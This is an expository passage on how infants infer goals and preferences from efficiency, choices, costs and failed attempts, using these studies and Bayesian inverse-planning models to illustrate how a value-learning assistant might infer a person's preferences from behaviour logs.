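Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, pooled the jumping-disc experiments and later experiments based on them, covering 15 papers and 1,020 infants between three and fifteen months old. This is a student thesis from the university in Tromsø, Norway, and should be weighed as such, though Wik's supervisor, who has published in this field, checked the coding.

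In the 36 experimental conditions, where the agent had first acted efficiently, babies looked longer at the inefficient action, with a standardised effect of 0.43. In the 17 control conditions, where the agent had first acted inefficiently, the effect was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The difference was clearly significant. The control result also suggests that babies weren't merely registering the picture on the screen, since they should then have looked longer at the new path.

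Wik's overall estimate of 0.43 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The average experimental condition had about 20 babies, and the largest effect came from a sample of 14. Including a broad range of published conditions can't make up for missing unpublished ones, though Wik considers the estimate good because the thesis included such a range. When Kunin and colleagues corrected for missing studies in their larger collection, their estimate shrank, and a similar correction would presumably lower Wik's.

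The two analyses also differ on how the effect changes with age. In Wik's analysis, the effect was 0.19 at three and a half months (not significant), 0.57 at six to seven months, 0.32 at eight to ten and 0.83 at twelve to fourteen. Kunin and colleagues found smaller effects in older infants. Their analysis covered infants only up to twelve months and included experiments on solid objects, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but the growth that Wik reports is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

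Another result from Kunin and colleagues supports the theory. In some of their studies, as in the jumping-disc test, the expected event was also the more novel one, so novelty worked against the effect. In others, the two test events were equally novel. The effect was about the same size in both groups of studies.

### Three-month-olds and infant chimpanzees

Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, so if they expect other people to reach efficiently, they didn't learn this from their own reaching. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 of them films of a person reaching over a barrier to a ball. Then the barrier disappeared, and the person reached either straight for the ball or along the same arc as before.

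When a gloved hand picked the ball up, the babies looked at both reaches for about the same time. With a bare hand, they looked slightly longer at the arc. The difference was much clearer when the ball lit up at the person's touch, with babies looking at the arc for 15.4 seconds and the direct reach for 12.4. It disappeared when the ball lit up half a second late with the hand still a short distance away. The researchers repeated this last comparison with new babies and got the same pattern. Babies this young seem to judge the efficiency of a reach only if they can see what it accomplishes.

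Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the original data from eight papers on 650 infants who could not yet reach. Some of the infants had worn "sticky mittens", Velcro gloves that let them pick up toys. The biggest differences, though, came from whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether its goal was unambiguous. According to Liu and Almeida's supplement, only 12 of the 30 conditions, with 264 of the 650 infants, tested efficiency, and all 12 came from two papers.

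This suggests that a value learner should look for actions with visible results. An assistant that logs Ana opening an app but not what she does there is in much the same position as a baby watching the gloved hand.

The evidence from chimpanzees is thinner still. Researchers in Louisiana showed the jumping animation to four infant chimpanzees, aged between five and eleven months, with a block in place of the small disc. After the block had jumped a wall, the infants looked at the needless jump for 6.0 seconds and the straight path for 2.4. After it had jumped with the wall behind it, they looked longer at the straight path, by 5.7 seconds to 2.7. The contrast between the conditions was significant, even with four animals, but the difference after the block had jumped the wall was not significant by itself. An earlier version with adult chimpanzees was retracted because the trials varied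 in length. Csibra and Gergely expect other primates to judge efficiency, and cite a study of monkeys in support. But they doubt that other animals share what they call human infants' "teleological obsession", the tendency to look for a goal even when there is no food or other obvious prize in sight.

### Inverse planning

Planning runs from a goal to a path. Inverse planning runs the other way: the observer sees the path, imagines how someone would plan for each possible goal, and asks which goal makes the observed path likely. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave this a mathematical form in 2009, using Bayes' rule:

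P(goal given path) ∝ P(path given goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything. The middle term contains the efficiency principle. It is high if the path is an efficient way to reach the goal and falls as the path gets more wasteful. Boltzmann rationality is a convenient rule for how fast it falls.

Suppose Ana can walk from her house to her bakery by the main street or by a side street. Measured in steps of fifty metres, the bakery is six steps away by the main street and ten by the side street, a detour of four steps. A letterbox on the side street is six steps from her door, or ten if she takes the main street to the bakery and then walks back along the side street. The assistant sees her turn into the side street and has to guess whether she is going to buy bread or post a letter.

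Suppose each step counts a quarter of a unit against a route, so that four extra steps count one unit, and β is 2 as before. She then takes the side street with probability 0.12 if she is going to the bakery and 0.88 if she is going to the letterbox. Based on past Saturdays, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bakery and 0.2 to the letterbox. When she takes the side street, it multiplies these probabilities by 0.12 and 0.88, which gives 0.095 for the bakery and 0.176 for the letterbox. Dividing each by their sum gives 35 percent and 65 percent, so the letterbox is now the more likely destination.

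Now suppose roadworks have closed the main street. Ana has to take the side street wherever she is going, so her turn has probability 1 under both hypotheses. The same turn is therefore no longer evidence of her destination, and the assistant is back to giving the bakery a probability of 80 percent.

The formula also covers the hidden wall. Say the assistant knows she is going to the bakery but can't see the main street, and puts the chance that it's closed at 10 percent. After she turns into the side street, its estimate rises to 48 percent.

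These figures depend on β and on the cost of a step, neither of which the assistant can observe. After her turn, the bakery's probability would fall to 7 percent with β at 4, but only to 73 percent with β at 0.4. An observer can also misjudge which movements are difficult. Csibra and Gergely mention an experiment in which infants expected a human arm to move in an anatomically impossible way because that looked efficient. An assistant that measures distance but ignores stairs will make a similar mistake about someone in a wheelchair.

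Another weakness of the formula is that it ranks only the goals on its list. If Ana walks past the letterbox and buys bread, the bakery is the only candidate left, so the formula assigns it certainty, even though someone who only wanted bread would be unlikely to take that route. Schachner and Carey (2013) state the efficiency principle in its negative form, that inefficiency is evidence against a goal, and point out that dance and ritual, which people see all over the world, fit it badly. A value learner should therefore check how well its best explanation fits the behaviour, as well as whether it fits better than the others, because a poor fit may mean that the true goal isn't on the list.

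### Babies and neural networks

In inverse planning, the designer writes the efficiency principle into the system. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether neural networks would learn it from examples. Their Baby Intuitions Benchmark consists of short silent films of simple shapes moving around a grid, designed to be shown to both babies and machines. They collected 288 responses from eleven-month-olds across six tasks, two of which concerned efficiency.

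The babies looked longer when a shape that had steered neatly round obstacles later took a needless detour. When a shape had taken detours from the beginning, their looking times did not differ significantly, although the difference between the two tasks wasn't significant either. The order may have mattered, since babies who saw the wasteful shape before the efficient one looked longer at needless detours by both. This fits Liu and Spelke's third experiment, in which babies expected a ball to move efficiently even though it had so far only jumped needlessly.

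The three networks had trained on thousands of similar films. Two predicted the shape's next move from its past moves, and the third predicted the next frames of the film. The researchers treated a network's largest prediction error in each film as the counterpart to a baby's surprise. None of the networks showed the babies' expectation of efficient movement. After the objects had changed places, all three made larger errors when the shape went to a new location than when it went to a new object, whereas babies were more surprised when it went to a new object.

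These results date from 2023 and describe three particular networks, so they are no guide to the models of late 2026. The distinction between predicting actions and inferring the intentions behind them is still useful. Stojnic and colleagues remark that AI systems typically predict actions such as clicks and likes directly, without inferring intentions. Such a system would correctly predict that Ana will take her old road to work tomorrow, without inferring whether she likes the road.

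### Ana's week again

Ana's drive to work closely resembles the test event of the jumping-disc experiment. Her old route was the quickest when it was the only one. The new road removed the obstacle, but she kept making the detour.

Behaviour that doesn't change when an obstacle disappears is weak evidence that the person is choosing it for its goal. Ana surely still wants to get to work, but the assistant should doubt its earlier conclusion that she enjoys the longer drive, because it reached that conclusion by assuming that she compares the roads every morning. Habits that outlive their usefulness produce this pattern, but so do other things.

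Her "fine, thanks" doesn't adjust either, since she says it after good nights and bad ones. Her thermostat setting also stays at 21 degrees in all weather. The assistant has some reason to discount all three.

Efficiency doesn't help a value learner interpret Ana's coffee order, because her click was a perfectly efficient way to get decaffeinated coffee and nothing about the movement shows that she wanted caffeinated.

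A deeper problem is that any detour counts as efficient if the goal is described specifically enough. Her Saturday walk to the bakery is ten minutes longer than it needs to be if she just wants bread, but it is efficient if she wants that baker's bread. Her drive to work is also efficient if her goal is to use the old road. The principle remains useful partly because P(goal) should be low for contrived goals, and partly because a learner can watch what she does when circumstances change, for instance if the bakery moves. How much the extra ten minutes reveal about the bread's value to her depends on the choices she had and what she gave up, which need separate treatment.

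An assistant with a long log can use changes that happened without its intervention, such as shops closing, roads flooding or products going out of stock. For each of Ana's regular actions, it can find the days when the most efficient way to reach the supposed goal was different, and check whether her action was different too.

### What the person knew

The check is fair only if Ana knew that circumstances had changed. If she had never heard of the new road, her old route was the efficient one given what she believed.

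How strongly Ana's choice of the old road suggests a habit depends on whether she knows about the new one. Suppose she either picks the better road afresh each morning or follows a fixed routine, and the new road is worth one unit more to her, with β at 2. A chooser who knows about the new road takes the old one with probability 0.12, while someone on a fixed routine takes it every time. Each morning on the old road then multiplies the odds in favour of routine by 8.4, and five mornings multiply them by more than 40,000. But if there is an even chance that she doesn't know about the new road, the first morning multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and even a year of mornings can't raise the total factor above 2, because they can't rule out that she hasn't heard of the new road.

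People can also act on information that the dataset lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the measurement. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to that dataset may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were poor.

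Benac and colleagues' method first fits the best single reward function to the record. It then holds this function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments to the rewards, separately for each patient or journey, that would make the recorded actions look close to optimal. If small adjustments are enough, the record probably contains most of the information the decision-makers used, but if large ones are needed, it may be missing something important.

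The researchers first tested their method on simulated travellers who turned left or right at a junction for a reason the learner couldn't see. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched nearly all of the travellers' moves elsewhere but only 68 percent around the junction. The new method raised this to 99.6 percent and placed its adjustments near the junction. In a cancer-treatment simulator, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's data.

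The third test used real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When the learner had only the time, the adjustments averaged 13.7. The average was almost the same (13.6) when it also had a few uninformative measurements, but fell to 5.6 when it had the full record. Even with the full record, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched only 63 percent of the clinicians' actions.

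The remaining 5.6 could reflect things the clinicians saw at the bedside but did not write down, or it could reflect their mistakes. The method can't separate the two, because it assumes that the decision-makers are close to optimal, and with large enough adjustments it could make almost any behaviour look good. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. It is reasonable for experienced doctors, but much less so for someone shopping for coffee late at night.

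The method can still show an assistant which behaviour to investigate. If Ana's behaviour is easy to explain except on weekday mornings, the assistant should find out what she knows on those mornings that it doesn't. Perhaps the radio warns her that the new road jams at eight. Or the log may show that she drove the new road one Sunday. She would then know about it, and her five mornings on the old road would be much stronger evidence that she prefers it.

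## Choice and cost: what was passed over and what was paid

Ana's choice of bakery is evidence of her preference because she passed over a nearer shop that was open and walked ten extra minutes to the farther one. Babies seem to use both the options someone passed over and the effort they made to infer what that person prefers.

### One object or two

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, showed five-month-olds a self-moving box that repeatedly approached a cone while a cylinder stood nearby. The objects then changed places, as in Woodward's test, and the babies looked longer when the box went to the cylinder. Other babies saw the same approaches without the cylinder, which appeared only for the test. They looked about equally long whichever object the box approached.

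Later experiments found the same pattern in babies from three and a half to twelve and a half months old, whether the agent was a person or a box. It also appeared when the second object was there all along but hidden from the agent. Babies apparently take account of the agent's options, which may be fewer than those the babies can see.

The usual explanation, given for example in *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, is that someone may reach for a lone object simply because nothing else is available. In that study, seven-month-olds watched a woman choose a toy egg over a toy tree, and looked longer when she later reached for the tree. The researchers used a one-object version to check whether the babies had merely come to associate her hand with the egg. Babies could form that association just as easily with the egg on its own, so if the effect disappears when the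 tree is missing, association is a poor explanation.

The Boltzmann formula gives the same result. If a person has only one option, its probability is 1 whatever they like, so choosing it is no evidence of their preferences. In practice people nearly always have a second option, which is to decline. If the canteen at Ana's work serves only soup, her eating it shows only that she prefers soup to skipping lunch.

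When a person has a real choice, babies also seem to judge how far that person's preference extends. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports in its full title that thirteen-month-olds generalise a person's preference to other objects of the same kind, but not to other people. The same assumption is a sensible starting point for a value learner. If Ana picks a rye loaf over a white one, she will probably like other rye loaves, but her brother may not.

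### A detour to the only object

Luo and Baillargeon thought babies in the one-object condition did attribute a goal to the box, but could not predict what it would do once it had a new option. Hernik and Southgate objected that this would make goals nearly useless for prediction, because new options turn up all the time. Someone who sees one person chasing another into a crowd expects the chase to continue, without first finding out how the pursuer feels about everyone else there.

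Babies may not attribute a goal to an agent that moves straight to a lone object, because that approach offers too little evidence of one. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* tested this idea with a red block that had to go around a wall to reach the only object. After a second object appeared, the sixteen babies looked for 10.8 seconds when the block approached the new object and 7.4 seconds when it approached the old one. Another sixteen saw the block make a similar detour with no wall in the way, and their looking times of 5.1 and 6.0 seconds did not differ significantly.

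A second experiment tested whether the wall had helped merely because it gave the block something to reject. The block took the same wide path, but around a wall too short to make the detour necessary. These sixteen babies also did not look longer when the block approached the new object (7.6 seconds, against 9.7 for the old one). Persistence alone was therefore not enough, since the block had been equally persistent in all three groups. The babies expected it to return to the old object only if its route had been efficient.

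In *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants' attributions of goals*, Hernik and Southgate summarise and answer the replies that the journal published from other researchers. Two of the replies, by Luo and Choi and by Kuhlmeier and Robson, argued that babies do see a straight approach to a lone object as having a goal, but have no reason to expect the agent to stick with that object. Luo and Choi thought the detour gave babies a reason, because an agent that goes to so much trouble must like the object.

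Hernik and Southgate answered that the needless detour was just as long and took as much time, so it should have looked like as much trouble. They also cited experiments in which babies expected an efficient agent to reach an object although they had never seen it arrive. In those cases, efficiency helped babies identify a goal, and whether the agent would stick with it was not at issue. They conceded that their conclusion goes against adult intuition and that relying on a single kind of test is risky, and suggested looking for goal-related activity in babies' brains. *Goal representation in the infant brain* (2014) later found evidence that a region of the parietal cortex represents goals even for actions babies can't perform themselves.

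With sixteen babies in each group, the experiment is too small to settle much. A value learner can avoid part of the dispute, because predicting that someone will return to an object doesn't require knowing that they rank it above a new one. Hernik and Southgate mention that babies in the one-object condition may attribute a broad goal, such as approaching an object, where other cues would lead them to attribute a narrower one, such as approaching this object. An assistant is similarly unsure whether Ana's goal on Saturday is any bread or that baker's bread.

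### Rare items and changing choices

What a choice reveals also depends on how common each option was. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) studied how young children interpret someone taking toys of one kind from a box. The children inferred that the person liked that kind of toy when it was rare in the box, but not when it made up most of the toys.

Suppose a basket holds 40 bread rolls, 8 rye and 32 white, and Ana takes five rye rolls. Someone grabbing five rolls without looking would do that about once in 12,000 tries. If 32 of the rolls were rye, random grabbing would produce five rye rolls 31 percent of the time, and her choice would be little evidence of her taste.

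A learner can miss this if it lists the options as "rye" and "white" and ignores how many rolls there are of each. Suppose Ana has no preference, and takes white rolls 80 percent of the time because 80 percent of the rolls are white. With β at 2, a learner that assumes both options are equally available will infer that white is worth 0.7 units more to her. Observing more of her choices won't reduce the error.

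People also choose differently on different days. Baillargeon and colleagues treat consistency, like efficiency, as part of a broader expectation that agents behave rationally. Duh and Wang found that infants can detect a pattern in someone's choices even when some choices don't fit it, but that the timing of those inconsistent choices matters.

Timing may also matter when babies judge people. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies puppets that either returned a lost ball or took it away. The babies preferred to look at puppets that always helped over puppets that always hindered. When a puppet acted out of character once, after four consistent acts, a preference for the more helpful puppet appeared in only one of the preregistered analyses, and it appeared in none when the inconsistent act came first. These experiments measured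 whom babies favour rather than what they think someone else wants, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

A value learner doesn't need to copy this weakness. If β is 2 and the gap is one unit, four choices of rye and one of white multiply the odds that Ana prefers rye by about 400, whatever their order. The order should matter only if her tastes might be changing.

Varying the alternatives is more informative than repeating one comparison. Hernik and Southgate cite a study in which an agent kept reaching for the same object while the objects beside it changed. Babies then expected the agent to choose that object over one they had never seen it turn down. If Ana buys rye whether the alternative is white, spelt or a baguette, the assistant can reasonably guess that she will also choose it over a new kind of loaf.

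### Jumps made and jumps refused

A choice between two objects shows which one the agent prefers if both are equally easy to get. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether babies can work out a preference without seeing such a choice. Liu gave the Harvard Gazette the example of a friend who will cross the street for coffee but not for tea. Anyone who had seen this would be surprised if the friend later took the tea when both were within reach.

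In the first experiment, 24 babies watched an animated circle and two other characters, a square and a triangle, which appeared one at a time. Each time, the other character jumped and made a noise, the circle set off towards it, and a wall dropped in the way. The circle looked up at the top of the wall, then either said "Mmmm!" and jumped over, or said "Hmmm…" and went back to where it had started.

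The circle jumped a low wall to reach the square but refused to jump a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium wall and refused only a high one. It reached both shapes equally often and refused both equally often, with the same sounds, and all its jumps took the same time.

In the test there were no walls. The circle stood midway between the square and the triangle, looked at both and went to one. The babies looked for 28.4 seconds when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. They seem to have expected it to choose the triangle, for which it had accepted the medium wall.

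High jumps are also longer and faster than low ones, so the babies might have been responding to length or speed. In the second experiment, with another 24 babies, the circle climbed ramps of different steepness. The babies again looked longer when it chose the square (30.9 seconds) than when it chose the triangle (27.1 seconds). But in both experiments the circle had climbed higher for the triangle, so the third used gaps in the floor. A ball first rolled into each gap and shattered, to show the danger. The circle then jumped a narrow gap for the square and a medium one for the triangle, rising to the same height each time. The 32 babies looked for 23.1 seconds when it chose the square and 17.5 seconds when it chose the triangle.

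Across all 80 babies, the standardised effect was 0.42. The researchers had fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance, and the result held for three kinds of physical effort, so it is more credible than a single experiment of this size would be.

### What the jumps imply about the rewards

Liu and colleagues explain the result with the "naive utility calculus", an account of how people interpret each other's actions. An observer who uses it assumes that agents try to get as much utility as they can, and that utility is a reward minus a cost:

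U(action, outcome) = R(outcome) − C(action)

The observer assumes that the cost depends on both the agent and the situation, so a wall that is easy for one agent may be too hard for another. If turning back has a utility of zero, the circle should jump whenever the reward is greater than the cost, so each time it jumps or turns back, the observer learns one inequality between reward and cost.

| Character | Wall | What the circle did | What follows |
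|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Low | Jumped | R(square) > C(low) |
| Square | Medium | Turned back | R(square) < C(medium) |
| Triangle | Medium | Jumped | R(triangle) > C(medium) |
| Triangle | High | Turned back | R(triangle) < C(high) |

Together, the two middle rows give R(square) < C(medium) < R(triangle), so the triangle is worth more. The observer doesn't need to know the cost of the medium wall, only that it was the same both times. The ranking depends on the refusal. Without it, the observer would know only that the square was worth at least a low jump and the triangle at least a medium one, and the square might still be worth far more than either jump.

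The other two rows show how large the difference could be. If the walls take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to get past, the square is worth between 1 and 2 units and the triangle between 2 and 3, so the difference is less than 2.

Real agents aren't this exact, so the model replaces the inequalities with probabilities. It applies Bayes' rule to rewards and costs together:

P(R, C given actions) ∝ P(actions given R, C) × P(R, C)

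With the same three costs and β at 2, the observer can compare two hypotheses, that the triangle is worth 2.5 and the square 1.5, or the reverse. The two events with the medium wall multiply the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7.4. The other two events reduce this factor to 4.4, because a circle that valued the square at 2.5 would have been more likely to jump the low wall for it, and one that valued the triangle at 1.5 would have been more likely to refuse the high wall. Starting from even odds, the observer gives the first hypothesis a probability of 81 percent and expects the circle to choose the triangle 74 percent of the time when both are equally easy to reach.

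It is less certain that babies reason like this. A baby who assumed that agents like best whatever they have worked hardest to get would have made the same prediction in all three experiments, without using the refusals. Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones based only on effort, only on rewards or on particular visible cues. Only the full model fitted both these experiments and earlier findings on goals and efficiency.

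*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) suggests a limit to how babies reason about utility. One experiment found no support for the idea that twelve-month-olds understand helping as an attempt to raise someone else's utility. A control experiment with the same animations showed that they did understand what the helped character was trying to reach.

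In the dispute about detours, these experiments lend support to Luo and Choi's suggestion that taking trouble to reach something reveals a liking for it, at least for ten-month-olds. The calculus may also explain why needless trouble doesn't count as evidence of liking. An agent that goes the long way round when a short way is open may not mind the distance, or may even enjoy it, so an observer can't tell how much of a burden the detour was.

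### The experiment as a short program

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the experiment in memo, a programming language for reasoning about what agents know, want and choose. One line of memo code is enough to specify that a man called Ali chooses a bar with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance), which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

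The model of the jumping experiment simulates the agent's body with a physics engine of the kind used in video games, and models its mind with memo. In a closely related program for the hidden-wall experiment, the cost of an action is the strength of the push that sets the agent moving, and the reward is 1 if the agent ends up at its goal. The jumping program first infers from the four events which character the agent prefers, then predicts what the agent will do in the test. Its prediction is the same as the babies'.

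Chandra and colleagues say that the prediction is not new. Earlier models of this kind often ran to thousands of lines of code that mixed the physics with the reasoning about minds. Separating the two would be useful in a value learner, because its designer could improve the estimates of how hard an action is without changing the rest. For someone in a wheelchair, the designer could substitute a route planner that accounts for stairs.

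The options and their costs still have to come from somewhere, and in another demonstration a language model supplied them from a short story. Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend attends, then buys a plane ticket to visit her. The program had to infer whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and scored every combination. Flying to Berkeley got 5, flying to Irvine −2 and driving to Irvine 4. With β at 1, Travis would fly 98 percent of the time if he were going to Berkeley and 0.2 percent of the time if he were going to Irvine, so the program concluded that he probably didn't think she studied at Irvine.

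This is a promising way to fill in what a log leaves out, but the scores are a language model's guesses about a typical traveller. They would be wrong for someone who is afraid of flying or has no driving licence.

An observer can sometimes infer costs from behaviour as well. *Ten-month-olds infer relative costs of different goal-directed actions* reports that babies notice whether an agent jumps over an obstacle or goes around it, and use the efficiency principle to judge which is less costly. If Ana always takes the stairs when the lift is open, the assistant should reconsider its belief that stairs are a burden to her.

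### The wrong list of options

To interpret a choice, a learner has to know which options the person had and noticed, and what they would have had to give up for each. Logs usually contain little of this information. A shop's records show what Ana bought, less often what was on her screen, and hardly ever what she considered and rejected. An abandoned basket is a valuable exception. If she gives up on a packet of tea when a delivery charge appears, but pays the same charge for coffee, she is behaving like the circle at the medium wall.

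Freedman, Shah and Dragan analysed what happens when a robot is wrong about the set of options a person chose from. They found that some errors did no harm on average, but others made the robot believe the opposite of what it should have believed.

Ana's bread can illustrate the severe kind. Suppose she likes rye one unit more than white, and unsliced bread two units more than sliced. The bakery has sold out of unsliced rye by the time she arrives, leaving sliced rye and unsliced white, so she buys the white. The assistant knows how much she prefers unsliced bread but is unsure whether she likes rye one unit more than white or one unit less. It also believes that the unsliced rye was still on the shelf.

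With β at 2, a person who likes rye would choose the white loaf from that imagined shelf 12 percent of the time, and a person who dislikes rye would choose it 88 percent of the time. The purchase therefore multiplies the odds that Ana dislikes rye by 7.5. If the rye sells out every week, five Saturdays multiply the odds by about 24,000, and the assistant wrongly becomes nearly certain that she dislikes rye. With the right list of options, each purchase would have multiplied the odds by only 1.1.

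The assistant does better if it accounts for its uncertainty about what was on the shelf. If it thinks there is an even chance that the unsliced rye had sold out, one purchase gives a factor of 1.9. It should also allow for the possibility that the same loaf may sell out every week, in which case it learns little more from purchases on later Saturdays.

### Ten minutes' walk

The assistant can now say more precisely what Ana's choice of bakery reveals. If she weighed both shops, then

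R(farther) − R(nearer) > C(farther) − C(nearer)

The right-hand side is ten minutes of walking, so the farther bakery is worth at least that much more to her. Her choice sets no upper limit on the difference. To find one, the assistant needs to see a refusal, as in the experiments with babies. If a closed bridge one Saturday makes the walk to the farther bakery twenty-five minutes longer than the walk to the nearer one, and she goes to the nearer one, the difference is between ten and twenty-five minutes of walking.

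Each part of this depends on facts that may be missing from the log. The near bakery was open and she walked past it, so she very likely knew it was an option. But if it had a fifteen-minute queue, the farther one was quicker. And if she enjoys the walk, she may not have minded the extra ten minutes.

The inequality also depends on the assumption that she compared the shops. If the assistant makes the same assumption about her drive to work, the more time she wastes by taking the old road out of habit, the more she will seem to prefer it. Giving up a lot is evidence of a strong preference only when there is some reason to think that the person weighed what they were giving up.

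Neither cue reveals her preference in the coffee order. The ordinary coffee was one row up on the same page, so she appears to have turned it down, and clicking on either would have taken the same effort.

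## Accidents, failed attempts and mistaken plans

An observer may be able to tell that Ana clicked on the wrong coffee from what she does next, though not from the movement of her hand. If she immediately goes back and clicks one row higher, even a stranger will suspect a slip. People often notice when an action goes wrong and try to correct it, whereas an outdated routine can continue for years without interruption.

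Babies often see adults make mistakes, such as dropping a spoon or fumbling with a lid. Psychologists have tested when babies can tell what the adult was trying to do.

### Toys that the adult never got to work

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed eighteen-month-olds an adult who failed three times at each of five simple tasks, without any word or expression of disappointment. The adult tried to pull a dumbbell-shaped toy apart, but his hand slipped off the end. He also tried to hang a loop on a prong, lower a string of beads into a cylinder, press a button with a stick and fit a plastic square over a peg. After the three failures with each toy, the child had 20 seconds to play with it.

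The ten children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 80 percent of their trials, compared with 76 percent for ten others who had watched the adult succeed. Children who had seen no demonstration performed it in 24 percent of trials, and those who had seen the adult handle the toys in some other way did so in 20 percent.

The adult's stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then above. Someone who wanted to tap the spot to the left would presumably have hit it every time, so scattered misses are better evidence of a target between them than three identical misses would be.

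In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a woman or a mechanical device try and fail to pull the toy dumbbell apart. The device's pincers gripped the dumbbell and slid off its ends much as fingers would. Afterwards, 60 percent of the children who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who had watched the device.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suspected that children in such experiments learn about the toys rather than the adult's intention. An adult who fails to get beads into a cylinder still brings the two together, which may be enough to suggest that one goes inside the other. The researchers repeated the experiment with 40 nineteen-month-olds and added a group who never saw the adult's hands. These children saw the beads beside the cylinder, then a cardboard screen, then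 the beads inside the cylinder. They performed the intended act in 48 percent of trials, compared with 54 percent after failed attempts, 76 percent after successes and 25 percent after unrelated handling.

The children's first actions also fit the sceptical explanation. Children began with the intended act 60 percent of the time after watching the adult succeed, but only 32 percent of the time after watching him fail. Those who produced it later may have worked it out by playing with the toy.

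With ten children in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between 48 and 54 percent. The children behind the screen had also seen the finished result, which is a bigger hint than a near miss. If the toy's movement were enough, the pincers should have worked as well as the woman's hands, unless children pay less attention to what a machine does.

*Re-enacting intended acts* (Bellagamba and Tomasello, 1999) confirmed that eighteen-month-olds complete what an adult has tried and failed to do, but found that twelve-month-olds seldom do.

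### Accidents, teasing and reaches that fall short

In 1998, Malinda Carpenter and colleagues tested whether children of 14 to 18 months distinguish accidents from deliberate actions. An adult said "There!" after some actions and "Whoops!" after others, and the children then had a turn. They copied significantly more of the actions followed by "There!", according to the summary in Canteloup and Meunier (2017), *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*.

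*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a later version of the task. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the box opens to reveal a fish. A child passes by pressing the button without flapping the lid. In that order, a child could also pass by copying the last action before the fish appeared, so a tester would need to vary the order to be sure that the child was relying on the words.

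Behne and colleagues (2005) looked at how babies react when an adult doesn't hand over a toy. Sometimes she teased them with it or kept it to play with, and sometimes she tried to pass it but clumsily dropped it. The babies didn't get the toy either way, but at 9, 12 and 18 months they reached, looked away and banged more when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues (2014) report in *Infants’ goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions* that later work extended the result to six-month-olds.

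A baby might be annoyed by teasing without working out what a clumsy adult is trying to do. Brandone and Wellman tested goal attribution more directly in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2009), using the logic of the jumping-disc experiment. Babies watched a man reach in an arc over a barrier towards a ball, which he got in some conditions and narrowly missed in others. The researchers then removed the barrier, and he reached for the ball either directly or along the old arc. Babies of 8, 10 and 12 months all looked longer at the needless arc after successful reaches, but only the 10- and 12-month-olds did so after failed ones.

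Brandone and colleagues tracked babies' eyes while a man was still reaching for a ball. Ten-month-olds looked ahead to the ball even when he never got it, while eight-month-olds did so only after seeing him succeed. As the failures went on, the ten-month-olds changed their predictions. A value learner should also change its predictions after repeated failures, but not its view of what the person wants. If Ana has failed to open a jar four times, the assistant should expect a fifth failure and still believe that she wants the jar open.

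### Two hands and one person

Spotting a malfunction depends on assuming that people don't usually work against themselves. Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, tested whether nine-month-olds assume this. Babies watched two gloved hands on a table while a screen hid whoever they belonged to. The white-gloved hand collected three blocks, lined them up and reached for a fourth, but the black-gloved hand grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to reveal either one person wearing both gloves or two people wearing one each.

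A comparison group of sixteen babies saw the same film without the fourth block, so the white hand was reaching for nothing in particular. They looked at the two people for 15.0 seconds and the single person for 11.2, probably because two people are more interesting. The sixteen babies who had seen the block looked at the two people for 10.4 seconds and the single person for 10.8. The conflict between the hands seems to have made the single person more surprising, which cancelled out the usual greater interest in two people.

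Another 32 babies saw both films, and the screen always revealed one person. They looked for 14.6 seconds after the film with the block and 9.7 seconds after the film without it, but the difference appeared only in babies who saw the film with the block first. These results are reasonable but not yet strong evidence for the assumption.

Mascaro and Kovács also tested how 40 fifteen-month-olds interpret contradictory information. An experimenter pointed to one of two boxes and said that a toy was there. Then either she or a second woman said "Oh!" and pointed to the other box. When the same woman pointed both times, 27 of the 40 children searched the second box first. When two women disagreed, only 16 did. The children apparently took the second gesture as a correction when it came from the same woman, but had no reason to believe one woman over the other when two disagreed.

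An assistant that learns from an online shopping basket needs some idea of who made each change before it can recognise a correction. Suppose decaffeinated coffee is added, removed and replaced with ordinary coffee. If Ana made all the changes, she was probably correcting a mistake, but if she shares the account with her brother, the two of them may disagree about coffee.

### Apes, macaques and dogs

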